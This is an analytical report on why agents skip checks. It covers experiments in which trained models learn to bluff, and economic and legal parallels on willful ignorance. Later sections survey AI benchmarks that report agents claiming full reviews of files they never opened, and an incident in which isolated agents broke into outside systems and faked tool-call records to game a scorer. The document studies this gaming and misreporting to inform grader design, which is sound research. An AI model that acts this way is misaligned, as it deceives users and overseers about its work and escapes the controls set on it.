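### Where the threshold moves

Some runs that started below the threshold recovered. All four runs on the two-step puzzles at pr/b = 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. This raised pr/b above 1 while the model was still making some honest attempts. If those attempts had died out first, the model could not have learned that they had become worthwhile. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the loss of honest attempts.

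Bottman and Oblomkov tested the explanation by replacing the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but the model could not raise it by improving. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. Before running the three-step puzzles at 0.92, they recorded their prediction that each run with a checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. No run with a checker survived, and every lottery run collapsed.

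Just above the threshold, models often got worse at recognizing bugs before they improved. The training set also contained correct programs, and learning to label those "correct" made the models more likely to label buggy programs "correct" too. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder's recognition of bugs fell to zero and had recovered only to 39% when training stopped. Phi-3.5-mini's fell to 7% and recovered to 49%. Training the coder on buggy programs alone removed the dip, but within 30 steps the model was labeling every correct program buggy.

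Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused a similar problem. At a ratio of 3, both code models recognized most bugs, but they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, these shares stayed about the same as before training. A designer who rewards only confirmed bugs can therefore end up with a model that reports bugs in many correct programs, much as a grader who rewards "not confirmed" too heavily gets that answer on everything.

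Training with the same payoffs can also make one model bluff and leave a more capable one honest. With r set at 1.39 times b, the original model's honesty on three-step puzzles fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. After the extra training raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, the model stayed at least 67% honest at those payoffs. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for confirmed findings at first and reducing it once the model is good enough at producing them.

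Models that had learned to bluff still represented the truth internally. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the two-step model's activations before training. After the model had begun calling every puzzle derivable, the classifier could still tell which ones were. In this respect, the model resembles the coding agent that sees its test fail and reports "done" because the grader seldom notices.

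The experiments measured which verdict a model learns to give, not whether it runs a check first. The code models only read each program, and the grader alone ran anything. The results are good evidence that training pushes reports toward whichever claim earns more on average, at least in small models. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps or fewer, and most of the collapse and survival points in the table come from a single run each. For the code models, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

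It is natural to infer that a model trained this way would also stop testing, since a test is useless to a model that will say "correct" whatever the result. The closest evidence that Bottman and Oblomkov cite is a 2026 paper by Deng and colleagues about models that judge programs. A judge rewarded only for its verdict tended to give the more common verdict without testing the program. Deng and colleagues therefore give a judge little reward for rejecting a program unless it also supplies a counterexample that holds up when run.

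## Whether finding a fault forces a worse choice

With the payoffs in the last section, a free test could be worthless to the agent but never harmful, because the agent could still report "done" after seeing its program fail. Good's proof relies on this option, since its fifth line assumes that A*, the act the agent would have chosen without looking, is still available after every finding. If some finding takes A* away, the proof fails and looking can lower the agent's expected payoff.

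A *triggered commitment* is a duty or restriction that applies only once the agent has found something. Many ordinary duties are triggered commitments. In many places, for example, people selling a house must tell buyers about the serious defects they know of but don't have to search for defects.

### A duty to admit faults

Suppose the coding agent always obeys a rule to report "not confirmed" when it knows its program is faulty. Two of its four plans for using the test involve reporting "done" after a failure, so it can no longer follow them. The best remaining plan is to report "done" after a pass and "not confirmed" after a failure, which is worth 8 no matter how watchful the grader is. An agent that doesn't test never learns of a fault, so it can still report "done".

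For an agent free to ignore a failure, the reliable test was worth (1 − p) times the larger of 0 and D − F, where D is the payoff for admitting a fault and F the expected payoff for a false "done". Without the freedom to ignore a failure, the zero drops out and the test is worth

(1 − p) × (D − F),

which is negative whenever F is larger than D. With p at 0.8 and D at 0, the payoffs are as follows.

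| Detection rate | F | "Done" without testing | Test, free to ignore a failure | Test, must admit a fault | Value of the test under the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8 | −0.8 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | −20 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

At a detection rate of 0.2, an agent with this duty should refuse a free test and even give up as much as 0.8 to avoid seeing the result. Above a detection rate of 1/3, the duty makes no difference, because the agent would admit the fault anyway.

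The duty also changes which agents have most reason to test. Without it, an agent with doubts about its program gains more from a test than one that is nearly certain. With the duty and a detection rate of 0.2, an agent that is 99% sure of its program loses only 0.04 in expected payoff by testing, while one that is 50% sure loses 2.

A flaky test makes the loss larger. Suppose the agent must report "not confirmed" after any failed test, and the test fails one correct program in ten. Testing is then worth 7.2, while reporting "done" without testing is worth 8.8 at a detection rate of 0.2. Half of the 1.6 loss comes from faults the agent has to admit, and half comes from correct programs it no longer gets credit for.

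### When honesty makes checking costly

At a detection rate of 0.2, an agent willing to lie has an expected payoff of 8.8 whether or not it tests. An agent that never knowingly lies has an expected payoff of 8.8 if it doesn't test and 8 if it does. So testing can lower an honest agent's expected payoff in a situation where it wouldn't lower a dishonest agent's.

The employer benefits from the test only if the agent reports a failure honestly, but only an honest agent has a reason to skip the test.

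Keeping the test secret doesn't help an honest agent, who would still have to admit the fault. Carl, by contrast, could profit from learning the state in the game with Rita if she never found out. *A Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* explains that standard economic models can't meaningfully produce deliberate ignorance, because if looking cost nothing, people could look privately and process what they saw perfectly. This assumes that people who look privately can still act as they would have without looking.

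An agent that skips a free test and reports "done" is arguably dishonest, since it has declined an easy way to find out whether the report is true. This objection is reasonable, and it suggests a better rule. If the agent may report "done" only after a passed test, an untested agent has to report "not confirmed" and gets 0. The test is then worth 8 at any detection rate. The agent does no better than under the duty to admit faults, but it can no longer avoid the rule by not testing.

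### Penalties for knowing, and duties to repair or stop

A grader can create the same problem without restricting what the agent may report. Suppose it deducts 20 for a false "done" that it discovers, but 60 if the log shows that the agent had seen the program fail. At a detection rate of 0.2, a false "done" has an expected payoff of 4 if the agent hasn't tested, and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 after a failed test. The agent would admit the fault and get 0, so the test is worth 0.2 × (0 − 4) = −0.8, just as under the duty. If the deduction for a knowing lie were 30, the agent would still report "done" after a failure and expect 2, and the test would be worth −0.4.

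Finding a fault doesn't remove any of the agent's options here. Good's theorem fails to apply because the payoffs depend on what the agent knows. If the grader instead deducted 60 for every false "done" it discovered, whether or not the agent knew it was false, an untested "done" would be worth 7.2 and testing would be worth 8, so testing would gain the agent 0.8. The heavier deduction discourages testing only when the agent can avoid that deduction by not knowing about the fault.

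*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller in a similar position. The seller sometimes learns privately what an asset is worth and then has a duty to tell buyers. An investigator catches some sellers who keep quiet, and those sellers must pay damages. A seller who never learned the value has withheld nothing, so he owes no damages under this duty.

A duty to repair any known fault has the same effect when the repair lowers the payoff by more than the agent would choose to accept. At a detection rate of 0.2, the agent would choose to make the last section's repair, which lowered its payoff by 3, so the duty changes nothing. If the repair lowers the payoff by 8, D is only 10 − 8 = 2. An agent free to ignore the fault would do so and lose nothing by testing, but an agent that has to repair it loses 0.4.

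A duty to stop can be worse still. Suppose finding a fault halts the whole project and the agent loses 5 for the unfinished work. At a detection rate of 0.2, the test's value is then 0.2 × (−5 − 4) = −1.8, and it is positive only at detection rates above one half. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, found that a duty to fix problems mostly didn't deter AI models from looking for them, though a threat of cancellation deterred some.

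### What the grader would have to pay

In all these cases, looking is harmless again if D is at least as large as F, meaning that admitting a fault earns the agent at least as much as it could expect from reporting "done" on the same faulty program without having looked. At a detection rate of 0.2, the grader would have to give a reward of at least 4 for an admitted fault. Raising the detection rate by 0.1 lowers this minimum by 3.

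With the flaky test, the grader has to offer a larger reward, because it must also make up for the correct programs that the test fails. At a detection rate of 0.2, an agent that must report "not confirmed" after any failure needs a reward of about 5.7 to be as well off as if it hadn't tested.

Rewarding admitted faults can't fully replace detecting false claims. If the grader never detects a false claim, it has to give an admitted fault a reward of 10, the same as for a working program. The agent would then have no reason to write a working program. The grader can at least avoid rewarding unchecked work by accepting only faults that the agent demonstrates, for example with a failing test that the grader can rerun.

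### Sellers who must publish what they find

Economists have found a similar problem in markets. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical. Making sellers publish whatever they find seems natural because they can often test a product more easily than their customers can.

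In a simplified example, buyers will pay 100 for a sound machine and 40 for a flawed one, and everyone thinks a given machine has a 0.8 chance of being sound. Testing is free, and buyers can't tell whether the seller has tested. An untested machine is worth 88 on average.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers pay 88 for a machine with no published result. The seller would then test in secret, publishing a good result to get 100 and hiding a bad one to get 88. Buyers can work this out, so they assume the result is bad if none is published, and pay only 40. The seller therefore has to test and publish good results, which earns 88 on average.

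If disclosure is mandatory, a seller who has tested can't legally stay silent, so buyers assume that a silent seller hasn't tested and pay 88 for the machine. Testing would also earn the seller 88 on average, so even a tiny testing cost or a slight dislike of risk is enough reason not to test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that face different costs of learning about their products' risks. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers know that some silent firms haven't tested, so a firm that finds a serious risk can stay silent without buyers being able to tell it from an untested firm.

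For example, suppose a product will cause a harm of either 2 or 6, with equal probability. A firm's profit is (10 − h)²/4 when buyers expect a harm of h, a case of the linear demand that Polinsky and Shavell work through. A test costs 3 for half the firms and 10 for the other half. The table leaves out these costs except in the last row, which compares them with the value of testing.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
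|---|---|---|
| Profit after finding a harm of 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Profit after finding a harm of 6 | 7.1 (stays silent) | 4 |
| Profit without testing | 7.1 | 9 |
| Value of testing | 4.4 | 1 |
| Firms that test | Half | None |

Mandatory disclosure lowers the value of testing in two ways. A firm with bad news has to reveal it, and a firm that hasn't tested earns more because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result.

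Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, testing always has some value even under mandatory disclosure, because a firm can adjust its price to what it finds. Mandatory disclosure therefore reduces testing when tests are costly, but no firm would refuse a free one. The coding agent is in a worse position because a grader that misses most faults rewards an untested "done" almost as if the program were certain to work, whereas buyers pay what they should expect an untested product to be worth.

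Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms have found, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so buyers hear more good news. The choice of rule stops mattering if firms must compensate customers for any harm, whatever precautions they took. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, and a firm that learns it can set a better price. Similarly, the duty to admit faults makes no difference to the coding agent when the grader catches every false claim.

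Regulators can also require the tests, and Polinsky and Shavell say that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if regulators could do this perfectly. In practice, regulators know too little to do so. US rules require mattress makers to test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't require a longer test or a test of whether the smoke is toxic. A company that suspects its mattresses give off toxic smoke can comply with the rules without finding out.

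The case for forced disclosure also depends on who investigates. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, but that buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent. A mining company would have little reason to survey a field if it had to tell the owner about any ore it found before making an offer. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that requiring even sellers to disclose does not produce the best outcome if they know more than buyers before they investigate. A coding agent usually has this kind of prior knowledge, since it wrote the program it is deciding whether to test.

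### People who distrust their later selves

*Strategic ignorance* means declining to learn something because knowing it would lower one's payoff or remove an excuse. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, show that it can help people who expect to give in to temptation. In their model, someone decides how much to consume of a good that may harm her later. She can learn about the harm for free, but she can't commit to future choices.

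Suppose a person will have the chance to smoke tomorrow. Smoking would give her a pleasure worth 6 and cause a later harm of either 8 or 20, which she thinks equally likely. Today she gives the pleasure and the harm their full weight, so she prefers not to smoke, whichever harm would follow. Tomorrow, with the cigarette in front of her, she will give the harm only half its weight.

If she learns nothing, tomorrow she will expect a harm of 14, count it as 7, and not smoke. If she learns that the harm is 8, she will count it as 4 and smoke, which by today's standards is worth 6 − 8 = −2. If she learns that it is 20, she won't smoke. Learning the truth is therefore worth −1 to her today, and she should avoid it.

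Unlike the coding agent, which would run the test if it could free itself from a commitment, she would read the research on smoking if she could make one. Carrillo and Mariotti also prove that, in their model, every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is better for all of the person's successive selves than the equilibrium in which she learns everything.

People also use ignorance to indulge themselves. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, *Strategic self-ignorance* reports that 58% of participants ignored free information about calories, and that this led the participants at risk to eat significantly more. People may refuse free evidence either to stay disciplined or to overeat, so an observer can't tell from the refusal alone whether it did them any good.

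### Experiments on moral wiggle room

People can also feel that knowledge creates a duty to others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people avoid knowledge for this reason. Participants chose between two options that paid money to themselves and to a stranger. The table gives the chooser's payment first.

| | Conflicting interests | Shared interests |
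|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| Option B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

When participants knew that interests conflicted, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger got four more. In another version, the two columns were equally likely, and participants could click a button to find out for free which one applied. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% didn't click, and that 86% of these chose A. Of the participants who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% chose A. Among all participants in this version whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, 37% chose B, compared with 74% when the conflict was known from the start.

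Good's theorem shows why this is puzzling. Suppose someone values a dollar for the stranger at 50 cents of their own. If they know that interests conflict, B is worth $7.50 to them and A $6.50, so they choose B. If they don't look, A is worth $7.50 on average. If they look and then choose, they can expect $8, so looking is worth 50 cents. By the same calculation, anyone who cares enough about the stranger to choose B when informed should want to look. Spiekermann concludes that preferences over how the money is divided can't explain the results by themselves.

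The behaviour makes sense if people feel bound to be fair only once they know that interests conflict. Someone who doesn't look takes A and keeps $6, while someone who looks has an even chance of finding a conflict and having to accept $5, so looking costs 50 cents on average. The formula for the coding agent with a duty to admit faults gives the same result if 1 − p is the 0.5 chance of a conflict, D is 5 and F is 6.

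One weakness of the original design was that finding out the stranger's payments took an extra click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students, half of whom made the choices. Each chooser had to open one of two folders, either to reveal the stranger's payments or to leave them hidden, so both options took the same effort. The researchers also couldn't tell who had chosen what. Of the choosers, 53% stayed ignorant. Where interests conflicted, the share choosing B fell from 78% when everyone knew the payments to 22% when they could avoid knowing. The sample is small, but the extra click evidently doesn't explain the whole effect.

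Larger samples give similar figures. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies of this game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) avoided the information. The share ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of this and related games, found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information and that this lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

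### Why people don't look

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people who act fairly do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Grossman and van der Weele model the concern with appearing unfair to oneself in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*. In their model, people judge their own character by what they do. Taking the extra dollar while knowing that it hurts the stranger is strong evidence of selfishness, but taking it without having looked is weaker evidence, so staying ignorant protects a person's self-image.

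Spiekermann and Weiss, in *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, explain the behaviour by the norms people think they must follow. Some people think the right action depends on the facts, whether or not they know them, so they have a reason to find out. Others think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. On this view, people who take A without looking may be following their own idea of fairness, even though that idea is convenient for them.

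Some participants may stay ignorant without trying to avoid the information. Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable share of the ignorance in these experiments. In one study, the share who stayed ignorant fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell again when they saw the information by default. In another, putting the decision to look and the decision about money on separate screens also reduced ignorance substantially.

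But inattention can't be the whole explanation. Even when not knowing is the default, participants readily look at the information if ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish, and some stay ignorant even when it costs them money. In a few studies, though, including some with Norwegian participants, researchers found no effect. The evidence suggests that some people avoid the information on purpose, but probably fewer than the 40% to 45% who don't look.

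A few people seem to avoid information in order to be generous. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which some participants didn't look at how much a kind act would cost them, apparently to avoid being tempted out of it. They found this behaviour rare and easily disrupted by small changes in wording or payment.

### Willful blindness in law

A law that punishes only people who knew a certain fact gives everyone else a reason not to find out. US courts respond with the doctrine of *willful blindness*, which treats people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it.

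A leading case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought an SEB fryer and copied most of its design. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha kept supplying the fryers to companies that sold them in the United States. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing those companies to infringe its patent.

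The Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, but that willful blindness would count as knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Pentalpha had met both conditions. Pentalpha had arranged a check but had withheld the information most likely to make the check find something.

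A grader could use a similar rule. Suppose again that it deducts 60 for a knowingly false "done" and 20 for any other false "done", and that it detects either kind with probability 0.2. An agent that gives its program a 0.3 chance of being correct expects 5.8 from an untested "done" and 3 from testing, so it should avoid the test. If the grader treats avoiding the test as knowing that the program is faulty, the untested "done" is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−4) = 0.2, and testing raises the expected payoff by 2.8.

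The high-probability condition applies the rule to the agents with the most to gain from not testing, since the loss from testing grows with the probability of a fault. But an agent that is 0.8 sure of its program doesn't think a fault highly probable, so it can still gain 0.8 by not testing. The deliberate-action condition leaves another gap, because an agent may leave the test unrun without taking any step to avoid it. To close both gaps, the grader could apply the heavier deduction to any false "done" that a quick, available test would have prevented, whatever the agent believed.

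## Whether AI agents skip checks that do not pay

An agent can do better by skipping a check when the burden of the check outweighs its benefit, or when finding a fault would force the agent to give up a reward it could otherwise expect to keep. These facts about payoffs don't show that any AI system skips checks because of them.

An agent might skip a check through *deliberate avoidance*, where it works out that looking would lower its payoff and decides not to look. It might also skip a check out of *trained habit*, without thinking about why, because its developers trained it with rewards that favoured attempts without checks.

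A habit of skipping tests could form whenever training reinforces an agent's highest-scoring attempts. For example, when the grader detects one false claim in five, the coding agent that always admits a fault it has seen averages 8.8 points without the reliable test and 8 with it. If the agent tests on some attempts and not on others, training will gradually make testing rarer, even if the agent never considers that a test might lower its score. Developers who train an agent to report faults honestly could therefore also make it less likely to test for them.

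The remedy depends on whether an agent skips tests deliberately or out of trained habit. An agent that skips them deliberately should start testing once it learns that the grader now catches every false claim, whereas one acting out of habit would keep skipping them until further training changed the habit.

### Offering a model the chance to look

Tafveez's SAFE benchmark comes closest to a direct test of deliberate avoidance. In each of its 900 scenarios, a model decides whether to launch an AI system in healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0. The model can launch at once or first inspect evidence that might reveal a problem. After inspecting, it can cancel, launch anyway, or launch after a partial fix. The scenarios vary the probability of a problem (10%, 40%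 or 70%), how serious it would be, what the inspection costs, and whether the evidence is a named report or a set of background records.

Tafveez ran every scenario five times on each of four models. When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

We can calculate the value of an inspection from the payoffs, but the prompts don't specify how often a problem makes a launch fail. If a serious problem always does, launching without inspecting has an expected payoff of 100 − 250q, where q is the probability of a problem. Inspecting first has an expected payoff of 100 − 100q, because the model can halt if it finds one. The inspection is therefore worth 150q, which is 15 points at 10%, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. If the problem is too mild to make a launch fail, the model should launch whatever it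 finds, so the inspection is worth nothing.

The models responded strongly to how serious the problem would be. o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the possible problem was a documentation error and in 89% when it was severe, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 51% to 98%. Opus 4.8 inspected in 85% of runs even for the documentation error, which could hardly have changed its choice. (The most severe problem is also of a different kind, a bias against a protected group, so the models may have been reacting to legal risk as well as to the size of the harm.)

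### Cost, duty and the threat of cancellation

In another experiment, Tafveez took 50 scenarios and changed only the prompt's description of the cost and consequences of inspecting. The table shows the share of runs in which each model inspected.

| | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
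| Looking is free, but any problem found must be fixed, which may delay or cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

The fall in the second row concerns the theorem's premise that looking costs nothing. A model that skips an inspection costing 60 points isn't necessarily avoiding knowledge. If a serious problem always makes a launch fail, skipping is right when the probability of a problem is 10%, breaks even at 40%, and is a mistake at 70%. Cost was clearly what mattered to the models, because when Tafveez made the inspection free in cases where they had skipped it, they inspected in 91% to 100% of them. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because they had drawn few inspections before, so the percentages in the table don't estimate how often models would skip across the whole benchmark.

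The third row concerns the premise that the same acts stay available after looking. A model with a duty to fix any problem it finds can no longer launch anyway. Losing that option doesn't lower its payoff when the problem is severe, because halting gets 0 and launching loses 150. But if the problem is mild, the model could have earned 100 by launching and may instead end up with a cancelled project. A points-maximizing model therefore has a reason to avoid finding out about mild problems.

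Only o3 reacted much as this reasoning predicts. With the duty but no mention of delay or cancellation, o3 inspected in 86% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 96%, so most of the drop came from the threat to the project rather than the duty. Among selected cases in which o3 had skipped the inspection under a duty, removing the duty made it inspect in 64%. The same change made Sonnet 4.6 inspect in 8% of its cases and GPT-5.5 in none. o3, the oldest of the four models, is therefore the best candidate for deliberate avoidance, although a model can also weigh the threat of cancellation as an ordinary drawback without preferring ignorance.

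The other models sometimes inspected even when doing so lowered their expected payoff. When inspection carried a 60-point penalty, adding a duty with a threat of cancellation raised the inspection rate from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus 4.8. A similar effect appeared in the main benchmark, in a condition where requesting the report could trigger a mandatory review and end the project. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 inspected almost every time, and even o3 inspected more. Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation makes inspection look like required procedure. If so, these models were following a learned sense of what a responsible professional does, which is also a trained habit, though a useful one.

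### Probability, and what the models wrote

Good's proof assumes an agent that weighs payoffs by their probabilities. For such an agent, an inspection is worth seven times as much at a 70% chance of a problem as at 10%. But raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% increased GPT-5.5's inspection rate only from 60% to 74%, Sonnet 4.6's from 60% to 81%, and o3's from 40% to 53%. Tafveez considers this a weak response from models that almost always explain their choices in terms of expected value.

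The models' response to a higher chance of a problem is not as weak as it looks. A perfect maximizer facing a severe problem and prices of 0, 10, 30 and 60 points would buy the inspection at half of those prices when the chance is 10% and at all of them when it is 70%. It would never buy one for a mild problem, whatever the chance. If half of the severity levels count as mild, its overall inspection rate would rise by about 25 points, not far above Sonnet 4.6's 21. Cases in which a model had skipped the inspection are better evidence of insensitivity. After the chance rose to 70% in these cases, GPT-5.5 inspected in 19%, o3 in 9% and Opus 4.8 in 66%. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher chance in more than 90% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Some of these cases may have involved mild problems, where skipping was still correct.

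Each model also had to explain its choice in three to five sentences, and another model sorted the explanations by type. No explanation for skipping gave strategic ignorance as the reason. In nearly all of them (99% to 100%), the reason given was that the inspection wasn't worth its cost. The rule for strategic ignorance was strict, since an explanation had to treat not knowing as an advantage, for example because a finding would delay the launch. But the sorter applied this rule to skips before any other, so the order of the rules can't have hidden such cases.

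Written explanations can leave out what influenced a decision. When Tafveez reworded vague "background materials" as a report that might exist, the models inspected in 48% to 80% of the selected cases where they had previously skipped, but they mentioned the new wording in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. The lack of explanations stating a preference for not knowing is therefore good evidence that these models don't explicitly reason that way, but weaker evidence that no such preference influences them.

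The points in SAFE are only text in a prompt, and the model isn't trained on them. The benchmark measures how already-trained models respond to a description of incentives, so it can't show which habits training on real rewards would produce. It also leaves out the detection rate. A failed launch always loses 150 points, so the payoff depends on whether the launch actually fails, and the model can't gain by fooling a grader.

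### Looking when nobody suggests it

SAFE also presents the model with the option to check, and a habit of not checking may appear only when nobody points out that option. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task description with an unintelligible placeholder partway through the work. The agent could ask what the task was or carry on acting. GPT-5.6 Sol carried on in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 94.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 36.7% in ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments.

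Asking would have taken one message, so it is hard to see what the agents could gain by guessing. Some agents acknowledged that the task was missing and then went ahead anyway. This looks more like habit than calculation. But the agents could still see their earlier actions, and may sometimes have inferred the goal from them.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a more ordinary kind of check, reviewing a set of files. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks: a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs, and three code repositories. They ran 12 models, mostly 20 times on each task, for a total of 1,140 runs. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Every set of files was small enough to fit in each model's context window, and the prompts asked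 agents to say how they had scoped the review.

Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent misled the user in its final report, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files and counted how many the reports missed.

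| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, but a user who reads such an admission knows to look further. When agents falsely claimed a full review, more than half of the defects were still in the files and the user had no warning.

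### Avoidance, economy or carelessness

At least three explanations fit these numbers. The agents may have avoided the files so they would not find something. They may have been saving tokens, which reading takes and making a claim does not. Or they may have lost track of what they had read.

Avoidance is the least likely, because the user of a review wants to find defects. An agent that finds one has done its job and can report it, so the finding creates no unwelcome duty. In the formula for the value of a check, D, the payoff for admitting what the check found, should therefore be high. The only thing an agent might wish not to know is that its review is incomplete, and it can know that without opening any files.

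It is harder to tell whether agents skip checks to save effort or out of carelessness. Runs that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as runs that had read nearly all of it. Miscounting may explain a false claim by an agent that overlooked one file out of thirty, but it hardly explains one by an agent that read less than a tenth. In a separate set of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to hand parts of the work to subagents (further copies of a model that report back to the main one) or forbade it. Requiring subagents made agents more likely to open every file, which suggests that the main agent's workload was part of the problem. But when reviews remained incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were still misleading, depending on the model.

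Smyth and colleagues didn't vary the effort of reading or the loss from a false claim, so their results can't settle the question. The rates also depend on the tasks. The researchers made the sets of files large and spread out, partly because smaller sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

Two proposed explanations for why agents claim to have done work they skipped both involve training. The first is that graders reward convincing summaries because they can't see whether the agent did the work, so a report that discloses a gap may score lower than one that hides it. This is the low detection rate discussed in earlier sections. The second is that training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it claimed to have done. It could then have learned to make the claim rather than do the work, and nobody would notice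 until the work became tedious. This explanation doesn't depend on graders missing false claims, because there were none during training.

### What developers acknowledge

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it and what risks they found. Smyth and colleagues quote several from 2026. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and its card for Opus 5 states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when its models were writing code. These passages confirm that the developers see the problem in their own testing, but don't establish why it happens.

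In 2025 OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the clearest case of a developer tracing false reports to what its graders could see, though it concerns reports and not the decision to check. OpenAI's remedy was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure, which amounts to raising D. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible evidently doesn't guarantee that it will admit to having stopped early on a possible one.

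There is some evidence that agents take the grader into account. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. According to an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the agents expected the scorer to read their records and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Agents that fake records because they expect someone to read them are responding to the chance of detection. This makes it more plausible that capable agents would deliberately avoid checks, but the tampering was meant to hide what they did and doesn't show that they refused to learn anything.

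### Agents that check almost every time

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents, seems at first to contradict OverclaimBench. The researchers ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They rebuilt the state of the computer at the moment each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official scorer on it, so they could compare the results of the agent's own checks with whether the solution was right.

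After reaching a complete solution, the agents began some kind of check in 99.53% of runs, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. The checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they found. Error messages were much more reliable than clean results, since 92.65% of the solutions that triggered an error message were wrong, while only 51.52% of those that passed were right.

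The two studies use different standards for checking. Luo and colleagues counted any attempt to get outside evidence about the solution, even listing a file to see that it exists, while Smyth and colleagues asked whether the agent had opened everything. An agent that nearly always starts checking but often stops too soon would produce both results. The payoffs also differ. On Terminal-Bench the scorer examines the finished work, so a false claim earns nothing, and a check often takes one command. Under Good's theorem, agents should check in that setting, and they did. By checking, they raised the average share of correct solutions from 31.9% at the first complete attempt to 57.3% at the end.

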